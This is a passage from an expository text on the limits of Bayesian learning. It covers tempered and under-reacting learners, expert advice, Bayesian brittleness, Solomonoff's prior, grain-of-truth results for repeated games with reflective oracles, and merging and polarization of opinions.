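For the fair coin with hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3, the log-odds become η × (heads − tails) × ln 2. A fixed η only delays overconfidence. After 10,000 tosses with η = 0.1, the learner is still more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis in about half of all runs. With η = 0.01, the odds after the same number of tosses are typically between 1:2 and 2:1, which puts the forecast probability of heads between 4/9 and 5/9. η would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√N to keep the forecast in that range as the number of tosses N grows.

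Slower learning is a disadvantage when one of the hypotheses is true. If the coin has bias 2/3, the ordinary learner typically needs about 20 tosses to become 99 per cent sure of it, while the learner with η = 0.01 needs about 2,000. Tempering also doesn't help in the guessing problem with hypotheses 0.45 and 0.95, because with a fixed η the posterior still concentrates on the hypothesis with the lower log loss.

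BayesBag, analysed by Jonathan Huggins and Jeff Miller, has a similar effect. It resamples the data many times and averages the resulting posteriors. For the fair coin, ordinary updating would push the probability of the hypothesis 2/3 towards 0 or 1, but the averaged probability is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 across runs.

### Prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice, a branch of computer science, drops the assumption that any hypothesis is true. The learner has K "experts", which may be hypotheses, programs or people, and aims to do nearly as well as the best of them on whatever sequence occurs. It updates their weights using the loss relevant to the task, so Bayes' rule is a special case.

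For guessing, the learner starts with equal weights and multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η) whenever that expert errs. On each toss, it follows an expert drawn at random in proportion to the current weights. Let pₜ be its probability of error on toss t. The total weight then shrinks by a factor of 1 − pₜ(1 − e^(−η)), which is at most exp(−ηpₜ + η²/8) by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. After T tosses, however, the total is still at least (1/K) · e^(−ηL), where L is the number of errors made by the best expert. Combining the two gives

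expected errors ≤ L + (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η reduces the last two terms to √(T · (ln K)/2). Suppose there are two experts, one guessing according to the hypothesis 0.45 and the other according to 0.95. Over 1,000 tosses, the learner makes at most 19 more errors in expectation than the better expert. For a coin of bias 0.6, that is at most about 420 expected errors, compared with about 600 for the Bayesian.

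The guarantee requires the learner to choose at random. If one expert always guesses heads and the other always tails, an adversary who can predict the learner's guess can make it wrong every time, even though one of the experts is right at least half the time. Like the log-loss bound, the guarantee also depends on the quality of the experts. On the doubling blocks, it is of little use unless one of the experts guesses that the last outcome will repeat.

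### Under-reacting to evidence

Massari examines a repair that resembles a well-documented human bias. After each observation, the under-reacting learner moves only a fraction α of the way from its old weights to the weights that Bayes' rule recommends:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × Bayesian weights.

In his example, the coin is fair, the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.7, and α is 0.2. The Bayesian's posterior concentrates on 0.4, so its forecasts stay wrong by 0.1. The under-reacting learner's weights never settle, because whenever its forecast gets close to 0.4, a mixture with a little more weight on 0.7 predicts better. Its forecasts move mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 and are more accurate on average than the Bayesian's. The same results hold for any α below 2/3 in this example.

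Massari also shows that the learner can never lose much by under-reacting. In each step, the weight of hypothesis i changes by the factor (1 − α) + αr, where r is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the actual outcome divided by the learner's own. The logarithm of this factor is at least α · ln r, because the logarithm is a concave function. Adding up over all steps, and using the fact that a weight never exceeds 1, gives

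total log loss ≤ loss of hypothesis i + (1/α) · ln(1/wᵢ).

With equal weights on two hypotheses and α = 0.2, the learner's total loss is never more than 5 bits above that of either hypothesis, compared with 1 bit for the Bayesian. This bound is 4 bits looser, but the learner avoids a loss that would otherwise grow with every toss.

Massari applies this to financial markets. In the simplest version, two traders have the same information and logarithmic utility, and the ratio of their consumption follows the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual events. The under-reacting trader does not lose everything to the Bayesian on any sequence, but the Bayesian loses everything to the under-reacting trader in the example.

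The advantage exists only if some combination of hypotheses is more accurate than each hypothesis alone. A Bayesian could therefore get the same advantage by adding all the biases between 0.4 and 0.7 to the prior. Massari replies that this slows learning if one of the original hypotheses is true, that some models cannot be combined this way, and that a Bayesian who is certain the truth is on the list sees no reason to extend it. The first reply is weak for coins, because the additional loss grows only like half the logarithm of the number of tosses. The second is more persuasive for the large, dissimilar models that forecasters use in finance.

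### When actions change the environment

All these bounds compare the learner with alternatives on the same sequence of observations. The comparison is fair if the learner only predicts, but if its actions influence later observations, a different policy would have produced a different sequence. Low regret on the actual sequence may then mean very little.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the learner always defects and its opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds the learner earns 104 points. Given the opponent's actual moves, defecting was the best choice in every round, so the learner has no regret against either fixed action.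 But if it had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have earned 300.

To estimate what another policy would have earned, the learner needs to know how the environment responds to actions it did not take. It can sometimes learn this by experimenting, but not if an experiment has irreversible effects, as in the earlier two-lever example.

### Bayesian brittleness

The failures so far involve a fixed prior that leaves out the truth. Two almost identical priors could also lead to opposite conclusions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) call this extreme sensitivity "brittleness" in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*.

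Some Bayesian inferences are robust to small errors in their assumptions. For example, a bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91. This probability barely changes if the number of coins is slightly off or the fair coins are slightly unbalanced.

Their theorem for continuous measurements, by contrast, covers most standard parametric models and any quantity one might want to estimate, such as a mean. However small a change to the model is allowed in total variation distance, if the measurements are precise enough, there are altered priors whose posterior estimates span at least the whole range of values possible under the original model. Collecting more data does not prevent this.

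In one of their examples, a parameter between 0 and 1 determines whether a distribution on the same interval leans towards low or high values, and the prior over the parameter is uniform. Under this model, a single measurement near 0.5 leaves the estimated mean at 0.5. The altered model is the same except that it gives almost no probability to a tiny gap around 0.5 unless the parameter is at least 0.999. After a measurement inside the gap, only those extreme parameters explain the data well, so the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1. The gap can be arbitrarily narrow, provided the measurement is even more precise.

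*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) considers priors that all give the same distribution to the mean, the mean square and any finite number of further moments. With sufficiently precise data, the posterior mean can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which of these priors is used.

A similar effect occurs with coins if the hypotheses can be arbitrary distributions over sequences. Suppose one learner is certain that the coin is fair. A second learner gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.999 and assigns the remaining 0.001 to a machine that prints a particular sequence of 20 tosses and then heads forever. The prior probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most 0.001. But if those 20 tosses occur, the second learner's odds in favour of the machine rise to about 1,000 to one, and that learner becomes almost certain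 that the next toss will land heads.

Someone has to design the altered prior to fit the data, which is an obvious objection. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the same is true of every analysis that looks for the worst prior in a class given the data. They also respond to the objection that such priors look unrealistic, arguing that the instability comes from the ability to learn. If every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior, which is perfectly robust but makes learning impossible. In one of their examples, the highest prior estimate of a certain probability is 0.5. The highest posterior estimate rises to 0.8 if the hypotheses' probabilities for the data may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2, and to 0.99 if they may differ by a factor of up to 10.

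They also concede that the range of possible posteriors is not the only measure of robustness. One could fix two priors in advance and ask how often random data would produce different conclusions under each. By that measure, the two coin learners are very close, since a fair coin produces the special sequence of 20 tosses only about once in a million runs. The theorem shows that for any data some nearby prior would have been misleading, which is much weaker than showing that a given nearby prior is likely to mislead.

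Under misspecification, even this second measure is sensitive to small changes in the prior. Owhadi and colleagues note that moving a tiny share of the prior's weight to hypotheses around the truth can make an inconsistent prior consistent. For example, if the learner with hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3 also gives a weight of just 0.001 to a fair coin, then after 400 tosses of a fair coin it will typically be more than 99 per cent sure that the coin is fair.

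## Why no single prior covers every environment

Widening the prior fixed several of the failures in the previous section, but only because someone who already knew the truth chose what to add. A designer who does not know the truth would need a prior that covers every environment that might occur, and no such prior exists.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Let Q be any predictor of coin tosses, and suppose a learner guesses whichever outcome Q makes more probable, with a fixed rule for ties. Let each toss be the outcome the learner does not guess. This determines a single infinite sequence, so the true distribution P assigns that sequence probability one. A forecaster who knows P predicts every toss correctly, but the learner is wrong on every toss.

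The learner also does badly under log loss. It gave each actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so Q(x₁…xₙ) ≤ 1/2ⁿ. Its regret against a forecaster who knows P is at least n bits after n tosses, so even weak dominance fails. Forecasting one half every time, regardless of the data, would have done at least as well.

The sequence can be simple. The learner in the first section had three hypotheses: a fair coin, a coin with bias 3/4, and an alternating machine that begins with heads. Its first forecast of heads is 11/16, so the construction makes the first toss tails, which eliminates the machine. Both remaining hypotheses give tails a probability of at most 1/2, so the learner keeps guessing heads and the sequence is tails forever. For Laplace's rule, with tails as the guess in a tie, the construction produces HTHTHT…, the alternating sequence from the previous section.

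One could add the alternating machine to the Laplace learner's prior with a weight of 1/1000. The forecast of heads on the first toss then rises slightly above one half, so the new learner's sequence begins with tails, which rules out the machine. From then on the learner follows Laplace's rule again, and its sequence is TH followed by HTHTHT… Adding that sequence to the prior would cover it, but the resulting learner would have yet another sequence that its prior does not cover.

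A learner gains only limited protection by randomizing its guesses, because the same construction, applied to the probabilities of those guesses, still makes it wrong at least half the time in expectation.

Any prior Q gives probability zero to all but countably many individual sequences, by the countability argument used earlier for coins, and there are uncountably many sequences. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, writes down the results and then reveals them one at a time. With probability 1, any given method of guessing the next result without seeing the list is right half the time in the long run.

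### Two priors drawn at random

The truth in these examples is deterministic, and a learner might do better against truths that resemble ordinary priors. Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, studied this possibility by drawing priors at random from a population. As in their earlier paper, they treat a prior as a tree with a forecast at every branching point, so drawing a prior means drawing all of its forecasts.

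In the simplest population, which David Freedman studied in 1966, each forecast is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Two such priors give forecasts within 0.01 of each other on about 2 per cent of tosses. The chance that they do so on ten given tosses in a row is about one in 10¹⁷.

Miller and Sanchirico prove a similar result for many other populations of priors. For any truth P that gives every finite beginning positive probability, a randomly drawn prior is, with probability 1, mutually singular with P, and its forecasts have no chance of converging to the true probabilities. The same holds for two priors drawn independently from one population, so two people with such priors would not come to agree about the next toss.

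What "most priors" means here depends on the population. No uniform distribution exists over all priors, because each one consists of infinitely many forecasts, so the theorem instead states conditions that a population must meet. Along each sequence, one of two conditions must hold:

- However far one goes, there are later tosses on which the forecasts are spread out, with only a small share of the population near any one value.
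- Forecasts on widely separated tosses are almost independent across the population, and their variance does not tend to zero.

If each person in a population believes that a coin has some fixed bias, and those biases are spread uniformly, the population meets the first condition. Each person's forecast never changes, and the chance of drawing someone with exactly the right bias is zero. In another example, every forecast is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen independently and with equal probability at each branching point. That population violates the first condition but meets the second. Even if the true probabilities are also always 1/3 or 2/3, a drawn prior will be wrong by 1/3 about half the time.

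The proof starts with a fixed sequence, along which the true probabilities are a list of numbers. Forecasts that stay spread out have probability zero of converging to that list. Because this holds for every sequence, almost every drawn prior has forecasts that fail to converge to the true probabilities on P-almost every sequence. The likelihood ratio Q/P converges with P-probability 1. If its limit were positive, successive values would become nearly equal, and the forecasts would have to converge to the true probabilities. The limit must therefore be zero, which makes Q and P singular.

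The theorem's conditions can easily fail for populations of actual learners. The sceptic and the optimist from the first section, for example, both model the tosses as independent with a fixed bias, so both update towards the observed share of heads. A population of such people would end up with nearly identical forecasts on every sequence, which violates both conditions. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that real people will disagree forever. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that theories of learning should take their restrictions on beliefs from evidence about how people behave.

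### Solomonoff's prior

If priors must have some structure, the widest choice might be to include every structure that a program can describe. Ray Solomonoff's prior does roughly this by covering every distribution that a program can approximate from below. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description.

This prior dominates every computable distribution, meaning every distribution whose probabilities some program can calculate to any desired precision. By the bounds in the earlier sections, if the true source has a description of 1,000 bits, the learner's total regret in log loss is at most 1,000 bits. If that source is also deterministic, the learner makes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence is. The prior covers the alternating machine, the doubling blocks and every other computable pattern in this discussion.

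Description lengths depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference has no effect in the limit but can matter in practice. The choice is more serious for agents. Leike shows that an unlucky or malicious choice of prior can make an agent behave very badly.

The more basic problem is that no program can calculate the forecasts of Solomonoff's prior. We can prove this with the adversarial sequence. If a program can calculate Q, another program can estimate each of Q's forecasts to within 0.01 and print the outcome with the lower estimate. (It may be unable to recognise an exact tie, but estimates are enough.) Q gives each printed outcome a probability of at most 0.51, so the learner's regret grows by at least 0.97 bits on every toss. If Solomonoff's prior were computable, the sequence printed against it would be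 too. The prior would then dominate that sequence and the total regret would be bounded, which contradicts its growth on every toss.

The same proof shows that no computable prior dominates every computable distribution. A prior that covers them all has to be harder to compute than any of them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

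A program can approximate Solomonoff's prior from below. It runs more and more programs for more and more steps and adds up the probabilities they have produced so far. The total for each beginning rises towards the correct value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing, because a program that has produced nothing yet may still produce something or may run forever. Some programs stall after a certain beginning, so the prior's probabilities for the two ways of extending that beginning by one toss can add up to less than the probability of the beginning itself.

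Solomonoff's prior also has an adversarial sequence, but a machine could print it only by solving the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program eventually stops. If the real world contains nothing that powerful, this gap in the prior is harmless, but the gap in any version that someone could run is not. Such a version has to limit the length and running time of its programs, because there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a computer that ran 10¹⁸ of them each second would need 40,000 years to try them all. These limits make it a computable predictor, so an ordinary program can print a sequence that defeats it.

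### A learner smaller than its world

An ordinary program can generate an environment that the learner can't learn to predict. On each toss, it runs a copy of the learner and prints the outcome to which the learner gave the lower probability. This takes only slightly longer than running the learner itself, and the program need not be much larger. A competitor who has obtained the learner's code and bets against its forecasts can create such an environment.

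Any learner that is physically part of its environment faces a more general version of this problem. The environment includes the computer that runs the learner, so an exact simulation would have to include the learner and its own simulation, along with everything else. The learner does not have enough computing power to run that simulation as fast as events happen. An exact model of the environment may well have a short description, and Solomonoff's prior would then give it a reasonable weight, but the learner could not use it to make forecasts in time.

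How much this matters for learning is disputed. On one view, the difficulty of learning depends on the class of hypotheses as a whole, not on the complexity of each one. Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses, both far too complex to simulate, but one predicts that the first toss of a coin will be heads and the other predicts tails. A single toss reveals which is true. A class of very many simple hypotheses can be much harder to learn.

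The reply is that the principle is correct but does not help. In this example, a learner that identifies the right hypothesis still cannot calculate what happens next. Outside such contrived cases, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. A class would also have to meet three demands at once: a designer who does not already know everything must be able to write it down, a learner with realistic resources must be able to learn it, and it must contain an exact description of the real universe. It is very hard to see what class could meet all three.

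The reply is a judgement about plausible classes rather than a theorem, but it seems right about exact descriptions. It leaves open how good an inexact description could be. Hypotheses close to the truth can be enough, as rational biases are for a coin whose bias is irrational. We don't know whether a learner smaller than its world has the resources to evaluate any hypothesis close enough for its task. It may not if the environment includes a competitor who reacts to its forecasts.

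### Learning to play against other learners

Competitors of this kind are normal in game theory. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) considers players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's moves and holds beliefs about the other players' strategies. Each then plays a best response, a strategy that maximises their expected payoff under those beliefs, with later payoffs counting for less.

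Kalai and Lehrer's main assumption is that the true distribution over the course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, the players' forecasts then merge with the truth. Each player is responding optimally to forecasts that are nearly correct, so play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The players need not know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

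The assumption holds only if each player's beliefs cover the strategies that the others actually choose, which are best responses to beliefs of the same kind. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

Small solutions are easy to find. Leike and colleagues describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is a class of strategies that cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The class contains one such strategy for every t, plus one that never defects first. Against any mixture of these opponents, the best plan is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This plan is also in the class. Two such players end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever.

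This no longer holds if the class also includes tit-for-tat, the copying strategy from the previous section's example. A player who thinks the opponent may be using tit-for-tat could gain by cooperating again after both have defected, since accepting a lower payoff for one round might restore cooperation permanently. No strategy in the enlarged class does that, so a best response can lie outside the class.

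### Two Laplace learners play matching pennies

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit a player who favors one side.

Suppose both players use Laplace's rule to forecast each other's choices and try to win the current round. Player 1 shows whichever side player 2 has shown more often, and player 2 shows the opposite of whichever side player 1 has shown more often. Each player shows heads if their forecast is exactly one half.

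In the first round both players show heads, and player 1 wins. Player 2 then wins two rounds, player 1 wins three, player 2 wins four, and so on. After 100 such streaks, or 5,050 rounds, player 1 has won 2,500 rounds and player 2 has won 2,550. The shares of heads tend to one half, as in the equilibrium, and so do both players' forecasts.

But every move follows from the earlier ones, so the true probability of heads is always 0 or 1. Forecasts near one half are therefore wrong by about one half in every round, and even almost weak merging fails. During the 101st streak, both players show heads 101 times in a row, and player 2 keeps losing because player 1 has shown slightly more tails than heads overall. Either player could win every round by working out the other's rule.

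Each player began by believing that the other was tossing a coin of some fixed bias, and gave weight to every possible bias. But the opponent was a learner responding to forecasts, and no prior over fixed biases covers that behavior.

### Beliefs that exclude the best response

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, if players respond optimally to beliefs that meet a certain diversity condition, each chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

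The game of matching pennies shows why no single prior covers every environment. Suppose both players' beliefs cover some class of strategies well enough for each to learn to predict any opponent from the class. Let s be player 1's best response to its beliefs, and suppose for now that s is deterministic. If s is in the class, and the class is closed under simple changes such as swapping heads and tails, then the class also contains a strategy for player 2 that predicts each move of s and plays the opposite side. Against that opponent, s loses every round. But player 1's beliefs cover this opponent, so player 1 should eventually predict its moves and win nearly every round. This is a contradiction, so s is not in the class.

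In games, a player can produce the adversarial sequence that a machine produced above. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that cannot all hold. Players must be able to learn to predict each other, the class of strategies must be closed under simple modifications, and it must contain a nearly best response for each player. The fourth condition, purity, extends the argument to strategies that randomise. It requires each randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, whose moves it always makes with at least some minimum probability. The theorem applies to games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player would rather see the opponent's move first than reveal their own.

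*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a larger class of games. Miller and Sanchirico had used an early version of the result to argue against the suggestion that all players might draw their strategies from one countable list. A common list would secure absolute continuity, but the players would somehow have to agree in advance on which of the uncountably many possible strategies to include, and the best responses to the list might still not be on it.

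Nachbar's theorem is less damaging in games where being predictable is an advantage. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that convergence to equilibrium requires players to learn to predict only optimal play, not every strategy in the class. He shows that players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games the theorem covers, including coordination games. For example, if both players win by showing the same side of a coin, neither has a reason to do the opposite of what the other expects.

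### Uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, argue that players in matching pennies cannot learn to randomise if they are uncertain about each other's payoffs. In the version Wyeth and colleagues describe, each payoff shifts slightly at the start by a random amount drawn from a continuous distribution.

A rational player randomises only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Suppose player 1 gets 1.03 instead of 1 for matching on heads, and cares only about the current round. Player 1 is then indifferent only if they expect heads with probability 1/2.03, or about 0.4926. At any other forecast, one action is strictly better and player 1 takes it. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that a forecast equals the indifference value exactly is zero, so neither player randomises. Each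 player's moves are then predictable in principle, and an opponent who did learn to predict them would exploit them, which would give the exploited player a reason to change.

Foster and Young describe this as a feedback loop. A player has to act while trying to predict the opponent, and the opponent may change plans after seeing the action. Forecasts therefore remain substantially different from the true probabilities for a positive fraction of the time. Foster and Young show that this failure occurs whatever learning rule the players use, Bayesian or not.

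### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class with a grain of truth by giving every program access to the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program, given this input, output 1 with a probability above p?" The programs may consult the oracle, so some questions concern the oracle's own answers. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

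Allowing the oracle to randomise avoids the adversarial sequence. Consider a program designed to defeat every forecast. It queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be false. Always answering no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. No other probability of answering yes is consistent. The program therefore behaves like a fair coin, and one half is the correct forecast.

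The oracle also handles programs that run forever without an output. It assigns their missing probability to one output or the other in a consistent way, so every program defines a proper distribution. A program can calculate a forecast by querying the oracle about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. A program with access to the oracle can therefore compute a mixture over all such programs, so this mixture, unlike Solomonoff's prior, belongs to the class it covers.

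Best responses also belong to the class. To choose between two actions, a player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff, then queries the oracle about that program. If the payoffs are equal, either action is optimal and the oracle may answer at random, so players can end up randomising without intending to.

One adversary of this mixture is a program that checks whether the mixture's forecast of heads is above one half, then shows the less probable side. The program has access to the oracle, so it is on the list with some weight w, and the mixture's total expected regret against it is at most log₂(1/w) bits. Whenever the forecast is not exactly one half, the program's move is certain and the mixture's regret grows by more than 1 bit. The expected number of such tosses is therefore at most log₂(1/w). On all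 the others the forecast is exactly one half, which is the kind of precise tie that Foster and Young's argument rules out.

### What the reflective class achieves

The class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues use it to prove that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions can be met, which the 2016 paper had claimed without a full proof. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, players who start with the mixture as their belief about each opponent eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually show heads and tails with roughly equal probability.

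Wyeth and colleagues explain how this is compatible with the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class violates purity. It contains a strategy that, in round t, consults the oracle about the t-th program on the list and does the opposite. No deterministic strategy in the class can always agree with this strategy, because it does the opposite of each one in some round. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because the class is countable and does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has enough freedom in how it completes programs that never halt to make the expected payoffs of two actions exactly equal.

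Players who do not know the game may keep playing suboptimally even if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives the truth a positive weight. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players are in fact playing matching pennies, but each believes that departing from a certain plan will probably mean receiving nothing ever again. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could do better by switching, but neither tries for fear of losing all future rewards.

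Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This forces the player to experiment, unlike maximising expected payoff under all the hypotheses together. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then in any computable game, known or unknown, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1.

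The computing power required is more than any computer has, but less than one might expect. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that converges to the correct one, though there is no way to tell how close a guess is. Their program builds a table of provisional answers. At stage k, it answers the first k questions to a precision of 1/2ᵏ, runs the programs concerned for k steps and checks the answers for consistency. If it cannot extend the table consistently, it revises earlier answers. It revises each answer only finitely many times, but nobody can tell which revision is the last.

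The construction also lets a learner include itself in its model of the world. Wyeth and colleagues apply it to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI therefore needs a prior that covers its own policy, which the reflective class provides.

All of this assumes that every player uses the same oracle. Many different reflective oracles exist, and for any distribution there is one that lets some program compute it. If two players use different oracles, one could therefore follow a strategy that the other's beliefs exclude. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify the assumption for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for people who share a culture or for the parts of a single mind.

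## What the convergence theorems show about rational belief

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem also applies when P and Q are the priors of two people, say Ann and Ben, even if P is not the truth. If P ≪ Q, Ann is certain that their opinions about all future events will merge as they watch the same tosses. If Q ≪ P as well, Ben is certain of it too.

Philosophers have used the convergence theorems to defend subjective Bayesianism, on which rationality requires only that degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and change by Bayes' rule. Critics object that this lets two scientists start from almost any opinions, which threatens the objectivity of science. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, traces the usual answer to Savage's work in the 1950s. On this answer, rational people agree on what is possible, see the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule,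 so their opinions merge and their different priors do no lasting harm.

The argument works well for the sceptic and the optimist from the first section. After 1,000 tosses with 333 heads, their forecasts of heads have moved from 1/9 and 8/9 to 0.331 and 0.338. They still disagree about some long-run events. For example, they give probabilities of about 41 and 59 per cent that the share of heads will settle above 0.3345. Gaps of this kind also close with more tosses.

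### Evidence that drives people apart

Over a finite number of observations, shared evidence can increase disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give an example with a single coin toss. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.1 to the claim that a drug works and Ben gives it 0.9. Both consider a coin fair and its toss independent of whether the drug works. Let A be the event that either the drug works and the coin lands heads, or the drug fails and the coin lands tails. Both give A probability 1/2. If the coin lands heads, A is true exactly when the drug works, so Ann's probability for A falls to 0.1 and Ben's rises to 0.9. If it lands tails, these two values are swapped.

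Suppose Ann is initially no more confident of a claim A than Ben is. Evidence lowers her confidence and raises his exactly when she considers that evidence less probable if A is true than if A is false, and he considers it more probable. In a 1979 experiment, people with opposing views on whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies, and both sides became more confident in their original views. Some psychologists concluded that no rational way of using evidence could produce this result. Nielsen and Stewart reply that Bayes' rule permits it.

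A defender of the original argument can answer that such disagreements are temporary, since enough data about the drug would lead Ann and Ben to agree. That answer depends on the premise that they already agree about what is possible.

### Does rationality require agreement about what is possible?

Coherence alone does not guarantee that two people's beliefs will converge as they see the same evidence. A person who is certain that a coin is fair and another who is certain that it has bias 0.6 are both coherent, but no number of tosses will bring them to agree.

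Nielsen and Stewart argue that absolute continuity could not be a further requirement of rationality. Anyone who proposes it must say which distribution everybody's prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to. For infinite sequences, no distribution would allow every prior to qualify. Telling people to give every possible event positive probability does not help, because there are uncountably many sequences. Telling them to match their beliefs to known chances does not help either, because people rarely know enough chances to fix a whole prior.

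The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement about which hypotheses have probability zero might partly define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this would settle by definition whether scientists agree. The objection is fair, but the suggestion still identifies a group to which the theorem could apply.

### Consensus or polarization

Nielsen and Stewart replace absolute continuity with local absolute continuity, a weaker assumption that they call shared evidence. Under this assumption, if Ann gives a finite initial sequence of observations positive probability, so does Ben. They also assume that the full sequence of observations settles every event of interest, as it does for coin tosses.

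By a theorem of Henri Lebesgue's, Ann's prior can always be written as a mixture,

P = δP₁ + (1 − δ)P₂,

where P₁ is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's prior Q and P₂ is singular to it. Nielsen and Stewart prove that Ann must give probability δ to their opinions merging and probability 1 − δ to the total variation distance between them tending to 1. She cannot expect the distance to settle at 0.6, or to fluctuate forever.

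To see why, imagine that the tosses come from P₁ with probability δ and from P₂ otherwise. In the first case, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem implies that Ann's and Ben's probabilities merge. In the second, some event has probability 1 under P₂ but 0 for Ben. Ann's probability for that event tends to 1, while Ben's stays at 0.

Suppose Ann gives equal weight to a fair coin and a coin with bias 0.6, while Ben is certain that the coin is fair. Then δ is 1/2. The distance between their opinions equals Ann's current weight on the 0.6 coin, so it starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.88 if 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads. Before any tosses, Ann thinks there is an even chance that the distance will converge to 1, while Ben is certain that it will converge to 0.

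Local absolute continuity is the weakest of the four conditions in the second section, so it is not surprising that consensus no longer follows when it replaces absolute continuity. Nielsen and Stewart nevertheless call this change to the theorem's assumptions mild, because absolute continuity still holds for every event that finitely many tosses can settle.

The word "polarization" can also exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose Ann has a uniform prior over all biases, and Ben gives positive weight to every rational bias and none to irrational ones. Ann is certain that the long-run share of heads will be irrational, and Ben that it will be rational. Their priors are mutually singular, so the distance between their opinions stays at 1. Yet for a coin of any bias between 0 and 1, their forecasts of the next toss converge, so their remaining disagreement has little practical importance.

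### Certainty about one's own success

Even when absolute continuity holds, the theorem guarantees merging only with probability 1 under the priors concerned. Clark Glymour and Earman complained that such results describe what Bayesians believe will happen, not what will happen. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, finds that a learner's probabilities converge on every sequence if the prior probabilities of the propositions it learns never become arbitrarily small. Guaranteeing that condition in advance would require a positive lower limit on the probability of everything possible. With a limit of 1/1000, the probabilities of the 1,024 possible outcomes of ten coin tosses would add up to more than 1.

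In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) develops the complaint into a charge that Bayesians are arrogant. By Doob's theorem, a Bayesian must be certain that their probability for any hypothesis about the sequence will converge to the truth. Belot argues that for some hypotheses, open-minded Bayesians fail to converge on typical sequences, even though they must assign this failure probability zero.

"Typical" here has a topological meaning. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite beginning can be extended to a longer one that no sequence in the set starts with. A countable union of such sets is meagre and counts as small. A set is typical if its complement is meagre.

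Before the first toss, the Laplace learner is certain that the share of heads will tend to a limit. But after any beginning, a long enough run of heads takes the share above 0.99, and an even longer run of tails then takes it below 0.01. A sequence that is typical in the topological sense keeps doing this, with the share returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, so it has no limit. The hypothesis that the share tends to a limit below one half is therefore false on such a sequence, yet the learner becomes nearly certain of it after each long run of tails and nearly certain that it is false after each long run of heads.

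### Is the topological standard a good one?

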